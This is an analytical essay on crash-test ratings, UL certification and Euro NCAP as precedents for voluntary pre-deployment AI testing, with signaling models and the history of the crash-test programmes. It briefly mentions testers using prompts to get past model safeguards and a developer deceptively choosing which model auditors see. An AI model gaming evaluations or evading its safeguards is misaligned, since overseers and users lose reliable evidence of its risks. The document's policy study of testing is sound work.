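# Voluntary Third-Party Product Testing in Automobiles and Consumer Goods as a Precedent for AI Testing

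## What the comparison claims and how a test can reveal a firm's quality

Third-party product testing is testing by a body that neither makes a product nor buys it for its own use. The best-known American examples are the crash tests behind the star ratings on new cars and the mark that Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing and certification body dating from 1894, allows on light bulbs and other household goods. In both cases the law leaves manufacturers considerable freedom, but a good result helps sell the product. People who want outsiders to test artificial intelligence often cite the two together. Their account is roughly that manufacturers resisted outside testing, buyers began to look at the results, and manufacturers ended up competing for good ones. On this view, AI companies could do the same without anyone forcing them.

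In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), Rune Kvist compares AI testing to car crash testing: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." His start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells audits, certification and insurance for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Kvist wants independent companies to assess whether customers can trust an agent, and he expects insurers to offer better terms for agents that pass, much as they do for cars with airbags. His commercial interest is a reason to check the comparison against the history of product testing, though it doesn't make him wrong.

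Fathom, an American non-profit, uses UL as its example instead. It wants governments to set safety goals and license private bodies, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify the AI companies that ask for it. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes the certificate as a "gold standard" seal and cites UL's work on smoke alarms and lithium batteries as a precedent. Shana Mansbach, Fathom's vice president of strategy and communications, made the same comparison on a panel in February 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). She said that products with the UL mark are the ones that shops sell and have a "huge market advantage", and that a school superintendent choosing between two chatbots would likewise take the verified one. Earlier in the session she had conceded that "there's not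 a perfect analogy".

The most literal borrowing from car testing is the Youth AI Safety Institute, a new testing laboratory modelled on crash-test ratings. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates films and apps for parents, announced the institute, whose funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its advocates are not very careful with the dates of crash testing. In *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Bruce Reed (2026) of Common Sense Media credits half a century of ratings by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Duffy, in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*, dates the start of independent crash testing to the mid-1990s. The federal crash-testing programme began in 1979.

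Gregory Allen, who moderated the panel with Mansbach, gave a different account of who wanted the tests. He said that carmakers "begged" for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that issues cars' star ratings for safety, because firms that spent money on safety wanted buyers to be able to see it. If Allen is right, carmakers put up little resistance, and car testing is a poor example for anyone hoping to persuade a reluctant AI company. Settling whether he is right requires checking the record of each programme.

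The advocates want pre-deployment testing of AI, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. The testers may work for a government institute or for a private group such as METR, a research non-profit. Goldman notes that METR evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before deployment. Testers mainly use evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks on one subject, such as biology or hacking. A high enough score suggests that the model has a dangerous ability and needs stronger safeguards. Testers also use prompts to try to get past a model's safeguards, and time how long that takes. A former staff member of the US government's AI Safety Institute told Lawfare that testing models before deployment was part of the institute's mandate from the start. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) found it unclear what authority would let a president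 require such testing, and proposed a voluntary trial period instead.

### What the maker is free to refuse

"Voluntary" can mean that a maker is free to refuse the test, to keep the result private, or to go on selling a product that failed. A programme can grant any of these freedoms without the others.

NHTSA selects the vehicles for its star ratings each year, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' trade group. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* describes the European programme doing the same, with a preference for new and popular models. A carmaker can't veto the choice or suppress a bad score, but it can still sell a car with two stars. A lamp-maker dealing with UL has far more freedom. It can decline to submit a lamp, keep quiet about a failure, and sell the lamp without the mark if a shop will stock it. Before release, an AI developer's position is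 closer to the lamp-maker's than to the carmaker's. The children's pyjamas in Reed's title fit neither case, because American sleepwear has to meet a federal flammability standard, which makes them a good precedent for regulation but not for voluntary testing. The claim that voluntary testing worked is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these freedoms the makers had.

Much of this depends on how the tester gets the product. In testing by purchase, the tester buys it on the open market and needs nobody's permission. In testing by submission, the maker supplies it, usually before sale, and can decline to. Purchase gives the tester the same product that customers get, but some customers may already own it by then. Submission can catch a fault before anybody is hurt, but it lets the maker choose the sample. Anyone can subscribe to a released chatbot and test it, but nobody can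 buy an AI model that is not yet on sale, so pre-deployment testing is testing by submission and has the same weaknesses. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that a developer could deceptively choose which model to show its auditors. The maker often pays the tester, too. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this in a reply to Fathom and to scholars such as Gillian Hadfield who favour licensed private overseers.

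How much a buyer learns from a test also depends on the form of the result. A graded rating is a published score that ranks products, such as one to five stars. Certification is a mark for products that meet a minimum standard, and it does not rank them beyond that. A buyer choosing among two five-star cars and one three-star car can rule out the three-star car, but a buyer choosing among three certified hairdryers knows only that each met the standard, not which met it easily. Kvist's crash tests give graded ratings and Mansbach's UL seal is a certification, so the advocates are recommending rather different instruments, even where they mention both together.

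### When taking a test is a costly signal

The standard explanation of why buyers can learn something about a firm from its taking a test comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant is. Spence argues that education can sort good workers from bad even if it teaches them nothing, provided that it costs the good ones less. In his example, weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and stronger workers are worth 2, and y units of education cost the weaker workers y and the stronger ones y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. A stronger worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. So only the stronger workers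 study, employers find their beliefs confirmed, and the arrangement lasts. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

A costly signal is an action that shows quality because it would cost a worse firm more than it could gain. For a safety test, most of that cost is the risk of failing. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 to a firm, the test costs 1, and a published failure costs 20 in lost sales and lawsuits. Safe firms pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30%. A firm that skips the test neither gains nor loses anything. Which firms take the test depends on what the tester lets outsiders see.

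| Outsiders see | A safe firm expects | An unsafe firm expects | Who enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and failures | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 1 = +6 | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 − 1 = −12 | Safe firms only |
| Passes only | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = +8 | 0.3 × 10 − 1 = +2 | Both |
| Only who took part | 10 − 1 = +9 | 10 − 1 = +9 | Both |

When failures are public, unsafe firms don't enter, so outsiders can tell safe firms from unsafe ones by who takes the test. Economists call this separation. When failures stay hidden, both kinds of firm gain by entering, so both do, and only a pass is informative. If half of all firms are safe, a pass raises the probability that a firm is safe to only three in four. When outsiders know only who took part, both kinds gain 9 and look alike, which economists call pooling, and outsiders learn nothing from the test.

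Axios' *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards* (2018), a piece about self-driving cars, predicted that companies opting for outside validation would show that they are "serious about safety". Participation does show this if the tester publishes failures. If the tester publishes only a list of participants, a careless company has as much reason to sign up as a careful one.

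For simplicity, the example keeps the gain at 10 throughout, which overstates what firms would gain under the weaker schemes. Buyers who knew that a quarter of the passing firms were unsafe would pay a passing firm less. But even if the gain fell to 7.5, an unsafe firm would expect a profit of 0.3 × 7.5 − 1 = 1.25 and would still enter. Buyers who understood that a list of participants was uninformative would pay nothing extra to a firm on it, so firms can earn the profit of 9 only while buyers misunderstand the list.

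Any penalty for a published failure between about 3 and 80 keeps unsafe firms out while safe firms still enter. A test fee between 3 and 9 would do the same even if failures were private, because an unsafe firm's 30% chance of passing would no longer cover the fee. Unsafe firms enter when the test is cheap and failures are private. Safe firms have little reason to want failures published until buyers become suspicious. As long as buyers pay the full 10 for a pass, a safe firm expects 8 if failures are private and 6 if they are published. Once buyers discount a pass to 7.5, the safe firm expects 5.75 with private failures and does slightly better with publication.

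All of this assumes that unsafe firms fail the test more often than safe ones. If both passed 90% of the time, no fee or penalty would separate them. In crash tests, whether this assumption holds depends on the dummies and barriers. Current AI tests may not meet this condition. On the Digital Watch panel, Stephen Clare, who co-led the writing of the International AI Safety Report, said that many current evaluations are too narrow to reveal much about real-world risk, and Mansbach pointed out that a model asked the same question ten times can give ten different answers.

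*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions that would lose the sender money, political support or reputation if it backed down. The brief sorts these signals by when the sender bears the cost. A public promise to test one's models ties the sender's hands, because the loss comes if it breaks the promise. Building a testing facility is a sunk cost. Continuing verification has costs that recur, and investing in interpretable models takes money up front that the firm may later recover. The promise to test is the easiest of these signals to send, and its force depends on somebody noticing when the company breaks it. It also has the same problem as the participants' list, since a company can do exactly what it promised without anyone outside learning how the test went. Brundage,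 writing before the American election of November 2024, judged that no pre-deployment testing in the industry had yet come close to showing outsiders that a developer posed no significant danger.

### What buyers can read into silence

Forced publication may be unnecessary if buyers are suspicious enough. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who may leave the label blank but may not lie. A sensible buyer takes a blank label to mean that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller foresees this and writes the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate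 them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything.

This process, called unraveling, is easier to see with several firms. Suppose there are five firms, with qualities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers pay each firm what they expect its quality to be. If no firm takes a test, buyers expect the average quality, 3, from all of them. Firm 5 can earn more by taking the test and proving its quality. The average quality of the four untested firms is then 2.5, so firm 4 has a reason to take the test too.

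| Firms still silent | What buyers pay a silent firm | Best silent firm after a free test | The same firm after a test costing 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.4 |

When tests are free, every firm except the worst discloses, and buyers identify firm 1 by its silence. At a cost of 0.6, firm 3 still gains by testing, because it nets 2.4 instead of the 2.0 it would get by staying silent. Firm 2 would net 1.4 by testing but can get 1.5 by staying silent, so firms 1 and 2 both stay silent and buyers overpay for firm 1's product. A second outcome is also stable at this cost, because firm 2's choice depends partly on what buyers believe about silence. If buyers already expect firm 2 to test, they pay only 1 for a silent firm's product, and firm 2 prefers the 1.4 it nets by testing. At a cost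 above 2, not even firm 5 would be the first to test.

In practice, the fee is a smaller burden than the other drawbacks of testing. The speakers on the Digital Watch panel said that testing can delay a firm that is racing to release its product, and that an expensive model could leak from the tester. Allen added that a company that commissions a report and learns its product is unsafe may lose a lawsuit it would have won had it not known. This legal risk mainly affects firms that expect bad results, so it discourages firms with the worst products from testing without discouraging those with the best.

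Unraveling also requires a claim that someone can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "Our model is safe" is similarly vague until a tester turns it into a measurable result. Buyers must also be able to absorb the results. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has many facts and the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, as a developer would by publishing its five best test scores out of forty. A wary buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst of those reported.

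Real people are less suspicious of silence than the buyers in these models. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then had to make a decision. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and they predicted fairly accurately how the second players would respond. When these second players did not get repeated feedback on their mistakes, they generally underestimated how bad the withheld news was.

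In the five-firm example, if buyers value any silent firm at 2.5, regardless of which firms are silent, then at a test cost of 0.6 firm 3 also stays silent, since testing would leave it with 2.4. Firm 2 now stays silent even when the test is free. The feedback condition is especially hard to meet for safety. A family buys a car every few years and may never find out how it behaves in a serious crash, so it has few chances to learn what a missing rating meant.

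### Revealing safer products and causing them

A test that informs buyers can reduce harm in two ways. It may reveal which products were already safer, so that buyers move towards them (the selection effect), or it may cause makers to build safer products than they otherwise would (the improvement effect). Advocates tend to promise both. In its announcement, Common Sense Media credits crash ratings with showing consumers which cars are safe and with contributing to better vehicle design. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation describes federal star ratings as a way to inform buyers and to push makers to earn higher ones.

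Selection and improvement can each occur without the other. Spence's workers are a case of pure selection, because education sorts them without making any of them more productive. Children's pyjamas are closer to pure improvement. Reed reports that American deaths from burning children's clothes fell from about one a week to two a year within a decade of federal fire-resistance testing. His figures do not isolate the effect of testing, but even if testing caused the whole fall, knowing that two pairs both comply does not help a parent choose between them. Improvement can also remove the basis for selection. If every carmaker redesigns its cars until they earn five stars, the cars may be much safer, but the stars no longer help anyone choose between them. Statisticians call this loss of information at the top of a scale a ceiling effect. A maker can also design its product only to do well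 on the test, which raises the score without making the product safer.

The costly-signal example shows that a scheme much worse at telling firms apart may give them nearly as good a reason to improve. The reward for turning an unsafe firm into a safe one is the difference between what the two kinds of firm can expect. With failures published, the reward is 6, since the unsafe firm stays out and gets zero. With failures hidden, it is 8 − 2, which is also 6. The two rewards match only because of the numbers chosen, and the second falls to 4.5 if buyers discount the pass to 7.5. A published list of participants gives firms no reason to improve.

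Selection and improvement also require different evidence. Selection can be tested by comparing products on sale at the same time, to see whether people in highly rated cars come to less harm than people in poorly rated ones after adjusting for who drives the cars and where. Improvement requires an estimate of what makers would have built without the test, which nobody observes directly. A fall in deaths after a programme begins is weak evidence of improvement, because roads, laws and drivers were changing in the same years. Duffy's statement that crash testing led carmakers to make changes that save thousands of lives a year is a claim about improvement, so it needs that kind of estimate.

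As Duffy herself notes, AI complicates testing because models can gain new abilities and new risks from one week or month to the next. This hurts selection first, because a parent who looks up a chatbot's score may be reading about a version that no longer exists. The developer can still have a reason to improve, provided the tester keeps retesting the model.

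## The United States crash-test programme from 1979

In the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act of 1972, Congress told the Department of Transportation to find out how well different cars protect their occupants in a crash and to give buyers the results. NHTSA runs the resulting programme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). The agency crashed its first cars in 1978, but they were 1979 models, so histories of the programme use both dates.

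Joan Claybrook headed NHTSA under President Carter, when about 200,000 people a year were writing to the agency for safety information about cars. It had little to send them except jargon-filled engineers' reports. Claybrook couldn't make carmakers meet a tougher standard without a new rule or law, which would be slow. But she could crash cars at a higher speed than the legal standard used and publish what happened to the dummies.

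Claybrook gave the job of explaining the results to Jack Gillis, a young employee in the fuel-economy department who had worked in public relations. His *Car Book* gave every tested car a pass or a fail. Claybrook wanted it out before January 1981, when a new president might take over, which left Gillis less than a year. Most of the cars in the first edition failed. The book was published privately from the 1983 model year. It had sold more than 1.5 million copies by the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Vehicle Safety* (2005).

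### A crash at 35 miles an hour

NHTSA buys base models with standard equipment from dealerships. A cable tows each car into a rigid barrier at 35 mph, and the full width of the car's front hits it. The legal standard long used the same crash at 30 mph. The extra 5 mph increases the crash energy by 36%, because energy rises with the square of speed. The crash is like a head-on collision with an identical car, so the results can be compared only between cars of similar weight.

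In the original test, two dummies the size of an average man sat in the front with their seat belts on. Their instruments measured the deceleration of the head and chest and the load on each thigh. The head injury criterion (HIC) combines how sharply the head decelerates with how long the deceleration lasts. A HIC of 1,000 corresponds to about a one-in-six chance of a serious skull injury. The legal limits were a HIC of 1,000, a chest deceleration of 60 g and a load of 2,250 pounds on each thigh.

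Comparing the two speeds makes the 1979 law look stricter than it was. According to GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), cars in general had to pass a 30 mph crash test with dummies only from the 1987 model year, and the requirement was phased in until 1990. The older crash rules covered such things as windscreens and fuel leaks. A car that failed in the first *Car Book* had therefore exceeded limits that the law did not yet impose on most cars at any speed.

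The tester was a government agency and the makers had no veto, so the programme was voluntary only in that a model with a poor score could still be sold. Failing the legal test could take a model off the market, and a poor NCAP score usually led the agency to run that test on the same model.

Until the 1996 model year, makers also had a little influence over the tests because they could choose between two types of dummy. In cars without air bags, they mostly avoided the newer, more lifelike type, which gave an average HIC of 1,141 in the NCAP tests of 1990 to 1993, against 903 for the older type. Industry representatives told GAO that the high readings were meaningless when the dummy's head hadn't hit anything.

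### "Safety doesn't sell"

In the summer of 1980 Gillis visited a vice-president of Ford, who told him that safety doesn't sell. Executives at the other car companies had already told him the same. Ford had once tried to market its cars as the safest on the road, and had found in its research that people said they cared about safety but ignored it in the showroom. Gillis ran his own focus groups and found that buyers ignored safety because they assumed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe.

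Gillis was recalling, decades later, what a handful of executives had told him. Still, his account is hard to reconcile with Gregory Allen's claim that carmakers begged for NHTSA. It doesn't quite fit the story of resistance either. The big American companies fought NHTSA over a good deal in those years, but the executives told Gillis that nobody would care about the crash-test results.

Carmakers changed their cars anyway. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994), by Charles Kahane of NHTSA's evaluation division, reports that fewer than a quarter of 1979 cars kept within the legal limits at 35 mph, compared with over 60% of 1986–91 models. By 1993 nearly all cars met the head and chest limits at that speed, and the worst HIC was 1,459, down from 4,513 in 1979. Carmakers told GAO that they tried to design cars to meet the legal limits in the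 NCAP crash and used computer simulations to find problems before building prototypes. Some in the industry called the test a de facto regulation.

### Whether a better score meant fewer deaths

In its spending law for 1992, Congress told NHTSA to check the scores against real injuries and deaths. Ordinary death rates are little use for this. Among 1985–87 models, the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60, mostly because of who drives Corvettes. Adjusting for car size and the drivers' age and sex doesn't solve the problem, because the Chevrolet Nova still looked about a third more dangerous than the Toyota Corolla, which was essentially the same car.

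Kahane avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both cars are in the same crash, so how recklessly either driver was behaving beforehand no longer matters much. He used 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models or near-identical ones. He then calculated how many drivers would be expected to die in each group of cars, given the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, and compared this with how many did.

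In 125 of the collisions, one car had recorded more than 56 g in the dummy's chest and the other 56 g or less. The formulas predicted 68.2 deaths among drivers of the high-g cars and 77.6 among drivers of the low-g cars, but the actual numbers were 80 and 74. Relative to these predictions, the risk in the low-g cars was (74/80) ÷ (77.6/68.2) = 0.81, or 19% lower. Splitting the cars by head score gave a reduction of 14%, and splitting them by a composite of all the readings gave 26%. The 26% figure is slightly overstated because Kahane chose the composite's weights to fit these same collisions, though he found that an unweighted sum did almost as well. He estimated the overall reduction in risk at 15–25%.

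The difference came from the cars with the worst scores. Cars with exceptionally good scores did not do significantly better than cars with average ones, and Kahane warned that a low-scoring model was not necessarily more dangerous than a high-scoring one. *An Assessment of the Reliability of the NHTSA New Car Assessment Program* (1995), an engineering paper, quoted this warning to counter a NHTSA press release that encouraged people to use the scores when choosing a car.

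GAO reached much the same result from death rates in frontal crashes. It sorted the tested cars into fifths by their injury risk in the test. The worst fifth had a significantly higher death rate than the rest. The other four did not differ significantly from one another, even though their average injury risks ranged from 9% to 31%, or from five stars to three on the scale NHTSA had adopted by then.

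GAO also doubted that a second test would give the same score, since NHTSA normally crashed only one car of each model. NHTSA had once crashed twelve Chevrolet Citations built one after another, and their HICs ranged from 495 to 954. When GAO compared NCAP results with carmakers' own versions of the same test, the star ratings matched only about half the time. A buyer in 1995 could reasonably have used the ratings to avoid the worst cars, but not to choose between a four-star car and a five-star one.

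Head-on collisions between old and new models also show whether cars improved. Kahane calculated a risk index for drivers, where 100 is average, and compared it with the test results.

| Model years | Risk index in real head-on collisions | Cars with a poor composite score | Average HIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–82 | 119 | 49% | 1,052 |
| 1983–86 | 95 | 14% | 915 |
| 1987–91 | 91 | 9% | 827 |

Kahane declined to say how much of the fall in risk NCAP had caused. He named another important stimulus, the legal requirement for automatic protection, which carmakers met with air bags or automatic belts. But the timing is evidence against that requirement being the main cause. Most of the fall came with the 1983–86 models, whereas the requirement began to apply in the 1987 model year, and no car in NCAP had an air bag before then. Some makers may have been preparing for the rule, and others would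 have brought out better designs in those years anyway. Even so, this fall is better evidence that the testing improved cars than a general fall in road deaths would be.

### Whether buyers took any notice

The evidence that buyers rewarded the safer cars is weaker. Pruitt and Hoffer (2004), in *Crash Test Dummies?*, studied crash tests that American insurers ran and NBC's *Dateline* broadcast. The broadcasts had no effect on market shares or share prices, although the ratings closely tracked injury claims among cars of the same class. Pruitt and Hoffer suggest that the way *Dateline* presented the tests may partly explain the lack of effect. Another possible reason is that buyers already had fairly accurate expectations of the cars' safety.

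*Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* suggests instead that test results can affect sales. Subaru dealers who supplied figures sold 14% more Foresters in the week after the insurers announced a good result for that model, while sales of the Jeep Patriot fell by 2%. These figures cover only one week at dealers who chose to answer, so they can't show a lasting shift. Both studies concern the insurers' tests, so neither establishes whether federal scores affected sales.

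Carmakers came to believe that safety ratings influenced buyers. Companies told GAO in its 2005 review that safety and NCAP results had become an important marketing tool, and many advertised their five-star ratings. "Today, safety sells cars," Representative Cliff Stearns said at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in the 2003–04 Congress. He cited a 2002 survey in which nine of the ten features that buyers most wanted were related to safety. Ford's vice-president had questioned this kind of evidence in 1980, when he complained that people say in surveys that they want safety.

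If buyers hardly reacted in the early years, something else must have led carmakers to improve their cars. A poor score could lead to the legal test, and a company may fear a published failure regardless of its effect on sales. A private tester could have applied only the second pressure. The early improvement in American cars therefore supports a market in safety less than advocates assume, though it is good evidence for publishing results that the maker can't suppress.

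### Too many stars

At first NHTSA published the raw readings, which critics said left buyers confused. The Senate Appropriations Committee asked for something clearer, and in December 1993 the agency introduced its scale of one to five stars. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) sets out the reasoning behind the scale, which converts the head and chest readings into the chance of a serious injury:

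- head risk = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))
- chest risk = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))
- combined risk = head risk + chest risk − (head risk × chest risk)

A combined risk of up to 10% earned five stars, up to 20% four, up to 35% three and up to 45% two. A car exactly at the legal limits, with a HIC of 1,000 and a chest acceleration of 60 g, had a head injury risk of 18% and a chest injury risk of 20%. Its combined risk was 34%, which earned three stars.

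The star scale was generous from the start. The average combined risk was 51% in 1980, which would have meant one star, but by 1993 it had fallen to 19%, inside the four-star band. GAO found in 2005 that over 95% of the 49 frontal and 18 side crash tests run in 2004 had produced four or five stars. Most of the 234 models with ratings that year, including those carried over from earlier tests, also had four or five. In 2007 a new rule made carmakers print the stars on new cars' window stickers, but by then the stars no longer distinguished most cars from one another. The speed of the legally required test for belted dummies was due to rise to 35 mph the same year, which would make it as fast as the frontal NCAP test.

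The cars differed in safety more than their star ratings did. American insurers designed a side-impact test to imitate a collision with a sport utility vehicle (SUV), and 27 models got its lowest rating. NHTSA had given 21 of those models four or five stars. NHTSA's own test used a lower barrier, about the height of an ordinary car, and its side rating left out head injuries.

Some experts told GAO that the frontal test had also done harm. A heavy vehicle has more energy to absorb when it hits a fixed wall, so makers stiffened the fronts of large vehicles to get good scores. In a collision with a smaller car, a stiff front is worse for the people in that car. Claybrook, by then president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, agreed that her programme had fallen behind. In *GAO Report Confirms That Government Crash Test Program Is Out of Date* (Claybrook, 2005), she complained that the programme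 ignored roofs crushed in rollovers and used only male dummies.

NHTSA later added a side crash into a pole and put a small female dummy in the front passenger seat, but the complaints continued. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) complained of "starflation", saying that most vehicles got virtually the same rating. The Center for Auto Safety (2022), a consumer group, told NHTSA that buyers faced "a wall of 4 and 5 stars" and that the rating risked remaining a "participation trophy". Neither group gave a count that could be compared with GAO's.

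By 2025 the industry was complaining too. Bozzella (2025), head of the carmakers' association, wrote in *Vehicle safety is changing. NHTSA’s NCAP should too* that the programme wasn't keeping pace with new technology. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *21st Century NCAP Recommendations 2.0* asks NHTSA to review its plans for the ratings every three years and to set up an advisory committee of carmakers, suppliers, safety advocates and academics. It also proposes that carmakers report their own results in every part of the programme, which would get more cars rated, and that NHTSA audit them from time to time.

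The Center for Auto Safety had argued for nearly the opposite. It called the record of relying on manufacturers' tests "not encouraging" and wanted thresholds that rise over time, along with measurements that would show buyers which cars went well beyond the minimum. The Alliance's plan addresses slow updating and limited coverage, but self-reporting would not spread out the scores and would make the programme somewhat less independent.

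### The programme in 2026

In the programme's biggest recent change, NHTSA approved four tests of crash-prevention technology in late 2024: automatic braking for pedestrians, lane-keeping assistance, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that in September 2025 the Trump administration delayed changes to the programme by a year, after carmakers asked for more time. In May 2026 the Tesla Model Y became the first model to pass all four tests. Kelley Blue Book's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA’s New Safety Testing* called the tests the first meaningful change in a decade to the ratings on the window sticker.

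These tests are pass or fail, so they work more like certification than star ratings. In 2022 the Center for Auto Safety objected to letting a car pass the pedestrian test after avoiding the dummy in three runs out of five. Even requiring five out of five would be lenient, because a system that works 87% of the time would meet that standard about half the time.

The programme added pedestrian protection, a measure of how badly the front of a car injures someone it hits, in September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from ten manufacturers passed. The announcement did not give the number that failed. A car's page on the agency's website can also show its result as pending or "not submitted", because makers already report their own results for this test. A company can therefore decline to take part in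 this part of NCAP, which it never could with the frontal crash test. Buyers have to decide what "not submitted" means, and the players in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment would probably have assumed a better result than was warranted.

Automatic braking is also due to become a legal requirement. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported in November that NHTSA had proposed delaying the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

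## Euro NCAP from 1997 and the same pattern in India

European carmakers openly opposed crash-test ratings, and newspapers printed their objections the week the first results came out. This makes Euro NCAP, the European counterpart of the American programme, the best example of an industry resisting outside testing and later competing for good results. That account is mostly accurate, but it is hard to tell how much the ratings achieved on their own, because the carmakers had just lost a fight over the law and stricter legal tests arrived less than two years after the first ratings.

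### The fight over the legal test

Until 1998 European law required only one full-scale crash test, head-on into a solid wall at 50 km/h (31 mph). A car passed if its steering wheel did not move too far. The law required no instrumented dummies and no side crash. *Crashing Cars To Save Lives* (Ward, 2018) describes how this changed. David Ward campaigned for tougher tests in the 1990s and later ran Global NCAP, which helps set up crash ratings in poorer countries, so his account comes from the side that won.

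National research laboratories had designed a replacement test in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier with a crushable honeycomb face. One side of the car takes most of the load, as in many real head-on collisions, so the cabin is more likely to collapse than in a crash into a flat wall, which spreads the load evenly across the front.

In December 1994 the European Commission proposed a test with an angled barrier instead, leaving the offset test until more research had been done. The carmakers' association favoured the angled barrier test, which most cars could easily pass. Campaigners appealed to the European Parliament, where the Formula One driver Gerhard Berger spoke for them, and in 1996 Parliament restored the laboratories' offset test. It applied to new models from October 1998 and to every new car from 2003. So before anyone had published a rating, carmakers knew that their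 next models would have to pass an offset crash at 56 km/h.

The British Department of Transport paid the Transport Research Laboratory to find out whether crash tests could rank cars fairly. In March 1996, according to Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, the department would include the test results in its report only if the comparisons "prove fair to manufacturers". The following month, a minister said in a reply recorded in Hansard's *Crash tests* that manufacturers could watch the tests and see the results, and that the laboratory might repeat a test if its validity was in doubt.

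The project then gained partners with less reason to be cautious. The Swedish road administration, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor racing) and a consumer testing group joined in November 1996, and the British motoring clubs the AA and the RAC were members by January. Hansard (1997) records that the department had bought the cars it tested, two of each model, paying £8,500 on average for a small car.

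Carmakers could not withhold their cars, but they tried to stop the programme in other ways. The Independent's *Nice car* reported at the time that they had fought to keep European funding from it. Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for industry, wrote to safety organisations in 1996 to warn that such tests could damage the "brand image" of European manufacturers.

### Seven small cars

Euro NCAP published its first results on 4 February 1997. It ran the offset crash at 64 km/h (40 mph), which involves about 31% more energy than the coming legal test at 56 km/h. It also ran a side crash and tested how the car's front would injure a pedestrian. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three out of a possible four stars for protecting the people inside. The Vauxhall Corsa, Nissan Micra, Fiat Punto and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100 got one.

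Roger King of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British industry's trade body, told The Independent that the tests "have been designed on purpose so that cars fail them". Rover complained that the tests were too fast and more severe than the law required. Adrian Hobbs, who worked on them at the laboratory, replied that the tests had to use speeds at which people were likely to die.

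Green (1997), a motoring columnist writing that Saturday, reported the industry's further argument that a car strong enough to survive a 40 mph crash would endanger the car in front in a nose-to-tail collision. He replied that, by this logic, cars should be made of papier mâché. The stiffened fronts of large American vehicles later suggested that the argument had more merit than he thought. But it was a poor defence of the Rover 100, which was the lightest car in the group and collapsed.

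Anniversary accounts usually include a bolder claim, that no car could ever earn four stars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) attributes it to leading manufacturers, and The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) adds that carmakers said they would have to build battering rams. Both organisations were on the winning side of the dispute. King made a narrower claim in 1997, that cars were not built to these standards and therefore "cannot possibly meet them". He was objecting to cars being marked against an unannounced standard, and for most of the cars then on sale he was right. Somebody in the industry may well have made the bolder claim too, since What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports it from Matthew Avery, who has worked with the programme since it began, though he was also recalling it many years later.

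### Volvo, Renault and the end of the Rover 100

Whichever version the carmakers put forward, it didn't last long. The programme's second batch of results, due on 1 July 1997 (Hansard, 1997), covered 13 family cars, one of which got four stars. What Car? names it as the Volvo V40, but the result sheet from Euro NCAP (1997) shows that the laboratory tested a Volvo S40 1.8, a four-door saloon.

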